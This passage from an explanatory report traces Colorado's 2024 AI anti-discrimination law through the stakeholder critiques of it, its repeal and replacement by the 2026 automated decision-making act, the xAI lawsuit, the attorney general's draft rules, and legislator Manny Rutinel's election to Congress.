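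Rodriguez soon made concessions. On 13 June, nine days after Rutinel's press release, he signed a letter to the industry with Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser (State of Colorado, 2024). They accepted that a state-by-state patchwork posed "significant challenges" and said that businesses had highlighted a risk of "prohibitively high costs." They promised to work on narrowing the definition of AI and to focus on developers instead of smaller companies that use third-party software. They also planned to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact, and to make clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant taking a complaint to the attorney general.

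Rutinel and Titone did not sign the letter, and Rutinel has no recorded response to it. The planned changes would have removed much of what he had praised. An investigation after the fact usually depends on someone noticing a problem, and he argued that people harmed by hidden algorithms often can't.

### Self-assessment and the right to sue

Labor and consumer groups agreed with Rutinel about the danger but doubted that the law would do enough. At the House hearing, Alejandra Beatty of the Boulder Area Labor Council said that letting companies audit themselves for discrimination was too lenient. Sheila Traister, a member of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, warned about rules that were "primarily self-regulated by the industry" and said a weak law would be hard to undo.

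The Act did rely on companies' own tests and assessments, whereas New York City requires audits of hiring tools to be independent and public. Titone's reply about rulemaking partly answers this complaint too, since the attorney general could have set requirements for the assessments. Rutinel has no recorded answer. His committee amendment had tightened the disclosure rules and the affirmative defense but did not require an outside auditor.

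Consumer advocates also wanted people to be able to sue. Scherer told CPR News that unions and civil-society groups feared the bill "just doesn't have enough teeth." The EFF, a digital-rights group, later argued that no agency has enough staff to investigate every violation, and that industries can capture the agencies that regulate them. The group said Illinois and Texas grant similar biometric privacy rights, but people in Illinois have far more protection in practice because they can sue.

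That comparison is plausible, although the EFF did not give figures for it. A private right of action would also have raised the costs that worried start-ups, since they would have had to prepare for lawsuits from applicants as well as a possible investigation. Titone said that people who thought an AI had unfairly fired them could go to the attorney general, who could "double check" for bias, but the Act did not guarantee them an investigation. There is no record of Rutinel explaining why the Act left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

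The EFF also feared that the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would make it harder for people to prove discrimination. The Act applied the presumption to cases brought by the attorney general, so it did not directly change what a worker had to prove under ordinary civil-rights law, but it could have made the state's cases harder to win. In a presentation on algorithmic discrimination, the ACLU of Colorado listed the Act's presumption and affirmative defense and said Colorado still had a long way to go.

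Critics on this side were more willing than the business groups to accept the compromise. Kjersten Forseth, who testified against the bill for the Colorado AFL-CIO on 4 May, praised the law in Rutinel's press release a month later. Scherer disliked its "very weak enforcement provisions," its small-business exemption and its protection for trade secrets. He still told The Colorado Sun that it was "as good as I could hope for," given that he traced it to model legislation written by a human-resources technology company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

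Rodriguez also conceded that the bill was not everything he had wanted. Rutinel may have agreed, since he called the law a first step, but he did not say which protections should come next or whether they should include the right to sue.

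## The law's repeal and Rutinel's election to Congress, 2024 to 2026

The changes that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in June 2024 took almost two years. Polis formed a working group to propose revisions soon after the Act passed, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In May 2025 Polis and Weiser, joined by US Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, asked lawmakers to postpone the Act until January 2027, according to a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026). The legislature ended its regular session without changing the Act or its start date.

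Lawmakers tried again in a special session that August. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025) describes frenzied negotiations over whether to expand or weaken the Act's protections, with industry groups and consumer advocates lobbying hard. During the session, Rutinel argued for the AI Sunshine Act as a way to prevent secrecy. The legislature delayed the 2024 Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing its substance. Three bills to rein in the Act failed in 2025, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

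### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the new start date. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarizes the six constitutional claims. The company said that the Act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, which it called a violation of free speech. It also argued that the Act burdened commerce between states, and that key provisions were too vague, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. Colorado's own leaders had supplied some of the material. The complaint quoted the reservations of Polis, Weiser and other prominent Democrats with approval, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection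 law*.

The remaining ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. xAI said the Act wrote discrimination into the law by exempting AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It also argued that a company that has to monitor its results for disparities will feel pressure to adjust its system until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

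This argument challenges Rutinel's reasoning more fundamentally than the complaints about cost do, because checking whether a tool repeats old biases requires comparing results by group. In the hiring example, an employer that found the gap between men and women could have fixed how the tool measured experience or just added points to every woman's score. The Act didn't require adding points, but doing so is quicker than validating the tool, and some employers would probably have been tempted. The court has not ruled on the argument.

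Both sides asked for a pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. His order barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 Act, or any law that replaced it that session, until the court had dealt with xAI's planned request for an injunction. The 2024 Act was repealed on 14 May.

### The vote to replace it

A task force that Polis had convened negotiated a replacement in private for about six months. By March 2026, Polis had released draft language. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers used a tool as designed, and customers liable when they modified it or used it in a way the developer hadn't intended.

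The resulting bill, SB26-189, moved even faster than its predecessor. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows it entering the Senate on 1 May, passing there on 7 May and passing the House on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez again led it in the Senate, but two Denver-area Democrats, Jennifer Bacon and Monica Duran, replaced Titone and Rutinel in presenting it in the House.

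The House passed the bill 57–6, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rutinel voted yes, and FastDemocracy lists him and Titone as cosponsors. He helped repeal the law he had helped pass two years earlier. The caucus release quotes Bacon and Duran but not Rutinel, and no explanation of his vote has come to light, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about the duties the new bill removed.

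Other supporters gave their reasons for backing the bill. Bacon told the House Judiciary Committee that developers should explain their systems more to the deployers responsible for using them correctly than to the attorney general. Rodriguez said the bill was "not everything I would have wished for" but would still do more than any other state's law to tell people when AI was helping make decisions about them. Groups that had asked to change or stop the 2024 bill, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, supported this one. Mark Baisley, a Republican senator who usually fights regulation, said industry leaders "can live with this."

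Labor was less happy with the bill. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO told the committee that it "may be the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states. His federation objected that the bill dropped the discrimination analyses and added a grace period for violations. Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill but complained on the House floor that people still couldn't sue under the law, and promised to return with a stronger bill in 2027.

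### What the 2026 Act keeps and drops

The 2026 Act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist decisions about people. The Act covers an ADMT when it "materially influences" a consequential decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls the new framework "decidedly narrower." Most of the cuts are to duties meant to prevent discrimination in advance.

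| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers owed reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk program, impact assessment and annual review | Most deployers with 50 or more staff needed all three | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Due within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, limits, data and bias testing | Uses, limits, categories of training data, and instructions for human review |
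| Notice before a decision | Deployers had to notify each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of its data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role, with more on request |
| Correction | People could correct wrong personal data | Similar, but excludes opinions, predictions and scores |
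| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The 2026 Act gives companies more room to refuse human review but specifies in more detail what a review must involve. The old test, "technically feasible", was demanding because a company could almost always arrange for someone to reread an application. The new test, "commercially reasonable", lets the company argue that a review would cost too much. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and can't simply defer to the output.

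The 60-day grace period resembles the one the Senate removed from the 2024 bill. The attorney general must offer it whenever a violation seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires on 1 January 2030. A grace period seems reasonable for a missing notice, but it is less clear how a landlord could fix a violation that has already kept someone from getting an apartment.

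The 2026 Act is broader in some ways. It protects people outside Colorado who apply for a job or other opportunity in the state, while the 2024 Act protected only residents. It also has no exemption based on a company's size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. This change has a limited effect, because the 2024 Act excused small deployers mainly from programs and assessments that the 2026 Act doesn't require of anyone. But the 2026 Act no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it largely exempts most health-care providers.

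The 2026 Act also gives new help to people who sue under existing discrimination law. If an ADMT materially influenced the decision, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their relative fault. A contract can't shift that liability, so a software company can't make an employer pay for the software company's own discrimination. Developers generally aren't liable when a customer uses a tool outside its intended or documented purpose. These rules partly address the concern start-ups raised in 2024 about taking the blame for other companies' systems, but they apply only once someone suspects discrimination and brings a case.

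The rejected woman in the hiring example would still find out that software had played a role, and she could still correct the record of her 12 years of experience and ask for a human review. But her employer would no longer have to check whether the tool was discriminating, so the company might never calculate that women advanced at 65% of the men's rate. If it did, it wouldn't have to tell the attorney general.

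Rutinel worried mainly about biased systems and hidden ones. The 2026 Act deals mostly with hidden systems, and only for one person at a time. It contains some version of each protection he asked for at the August 2025 press conference, but it does not require anyone to look for the pattern of bias he had described in 2024.

### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The 2026 Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and Weiser has to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by then. His office published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). It held a public hearing on 26 October. No final version could be found as of early December.

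Much of the argument has been about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the Act, the output must affect the outcome and be more than a "de minimis," or negligible, factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis." Under the first, a factor was negligible only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it didn't become negligible just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor was negligible if it wasn't a "substantial factor," and it might not be substantial if independent information played a significantly larger role.

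Suppose a recruiter sees a low score from the software, reads the whole application and rejects the applicant. The score would probably count under the first reading, since it was more than trivial. Under the second, the employer could argue that the application mattered much more than the score. If the employer won that argument, the applicant would have no right under the Act to an explanation or a review. The employer in the hiring example would have trouble arguing under either reading that its tool didn't count, because it interviewed only the people the tool recommended.

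Weiser's office chose the second reading in a revised draft of 6 October, as the US Chamber of Commerce notes in its letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The choice brings back the 2024 Act's phrase "substantial factor" with a narrower meaning, because the new test also requires weighing the output against everything else the decision-maker considered.

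Both versions presume material influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The company can then rebut the presumption with evidence. Crenshaw supports the second reading but objects to this presumption, because a careful reviewer who independently agrees with the software would trigger it. That will sometimes happen, but the company knows how it made the decision and the applicant doesn't, so it makes sense for the company to have to provide the evidence.

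Applicants could learn more under other parts of the October draft than the Act's text suggests. According to Crenshaw, deployers would have to name their data sources, including particular data brokers, and give people their final score or ranking on request. The chamber wants to limit both requirements, partly because people might use scores to work out how a company's model operates.

Business groups also want more time. The chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules appear, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups at the October hearing. Weiser's office has kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy organization, testified that many of the draft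 rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility."

The xAI case may delay enforcement whatever the rules require. The April order gives xAI 28 days to request an injunction "after final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the 2026 Act and expected a request by 11 June. As of 16 November, the docket shows no request, and its only new filing since April concerns a lawyer's withdrawal. The order more naturally means that the 28 days begin when Weiser adopts the final rules.

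If so, the 2026 Act will probably take effect before anyone can enforce it. If Weiser adopted the rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the court would then need time to decide. The order blocks enforcement over any violation up to 14 days after that decision, and its wording doesn't limit this protection to xAI. So an employer that ignored the law in early January might never face a state case over it, unless the court changes the order. The order also doesn't specify what happens if xAI never files.

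### AI and the race for Congress

While the legislature was replacing the 2024 Act, Rutinel was running for Congress in Colorado's 8th District, which stretches from Denver's northern suburbs to Greeley. His opponent in the Democratic primary, former state representative Shannon Bird, had opposed the 2024 bill because she thought it went too far and would stifle innovation.

Outside groups with ties to the technology industry spent $5.5 million on television ads supporting Rutinel or attacking Bird, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary*. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave another $265,000 directly to his campaign. Axios wrote that the interest "appears tied to" his support for AI regulation. It reported that only two candidates in the country, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, had received more from AI interests, and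 both also favor regulation.

The inference is plausible, but it explains some of the spending better than the rest. It best explains the $977,000 spent by You Can Push Back. KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* notes that the group's only funder was Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supports regulating AI. Most of the remaining money came through groups that work to elect Latinos, which had an obvious reason to back Rutinel unrelated to AI. One of them, Somos PAC, received $2 million from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy through a related nonprofit. Another, Latino Victory Project, spent $1 million and doesn't disclose its donors.

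Bird responded that "our district isn't for sale." Rutinel's campaign didn't answer Axios's questions about the donations. The technology industry's trade groups had fought the bill he sponsored, so it would be hard to describe the spending simply as the industry buying a friendly vote. But voters had little way of knowing what some of the donors wanted.

Rutinel won the primary on 30 June, leading by 26 percentage points when the Associated Press called the race. The result is weak evidence of public opinion on AI. KUNC reported that he and Bird agreed on nearly every issue, and that he argued a district where about 40% of residents are Latino should have a Latino representative. On 3 November he beat Gabe Evans, a win that *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (Doerfler, 2026) called an upset.

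In Congress, Rutinel may have to vote on whether states can keep laws like Colorado's. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a draft measure, part of their Great American AI Act, that would let the federal government override state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). In 2024, Rutinel had hoped that Colorado's law would become a national standard. That hope is compatible with a strong federal law, but not with a federal ban that blocks state rules without replacing them. There is no known statement from him on the measure or on federal AI rules more generally.
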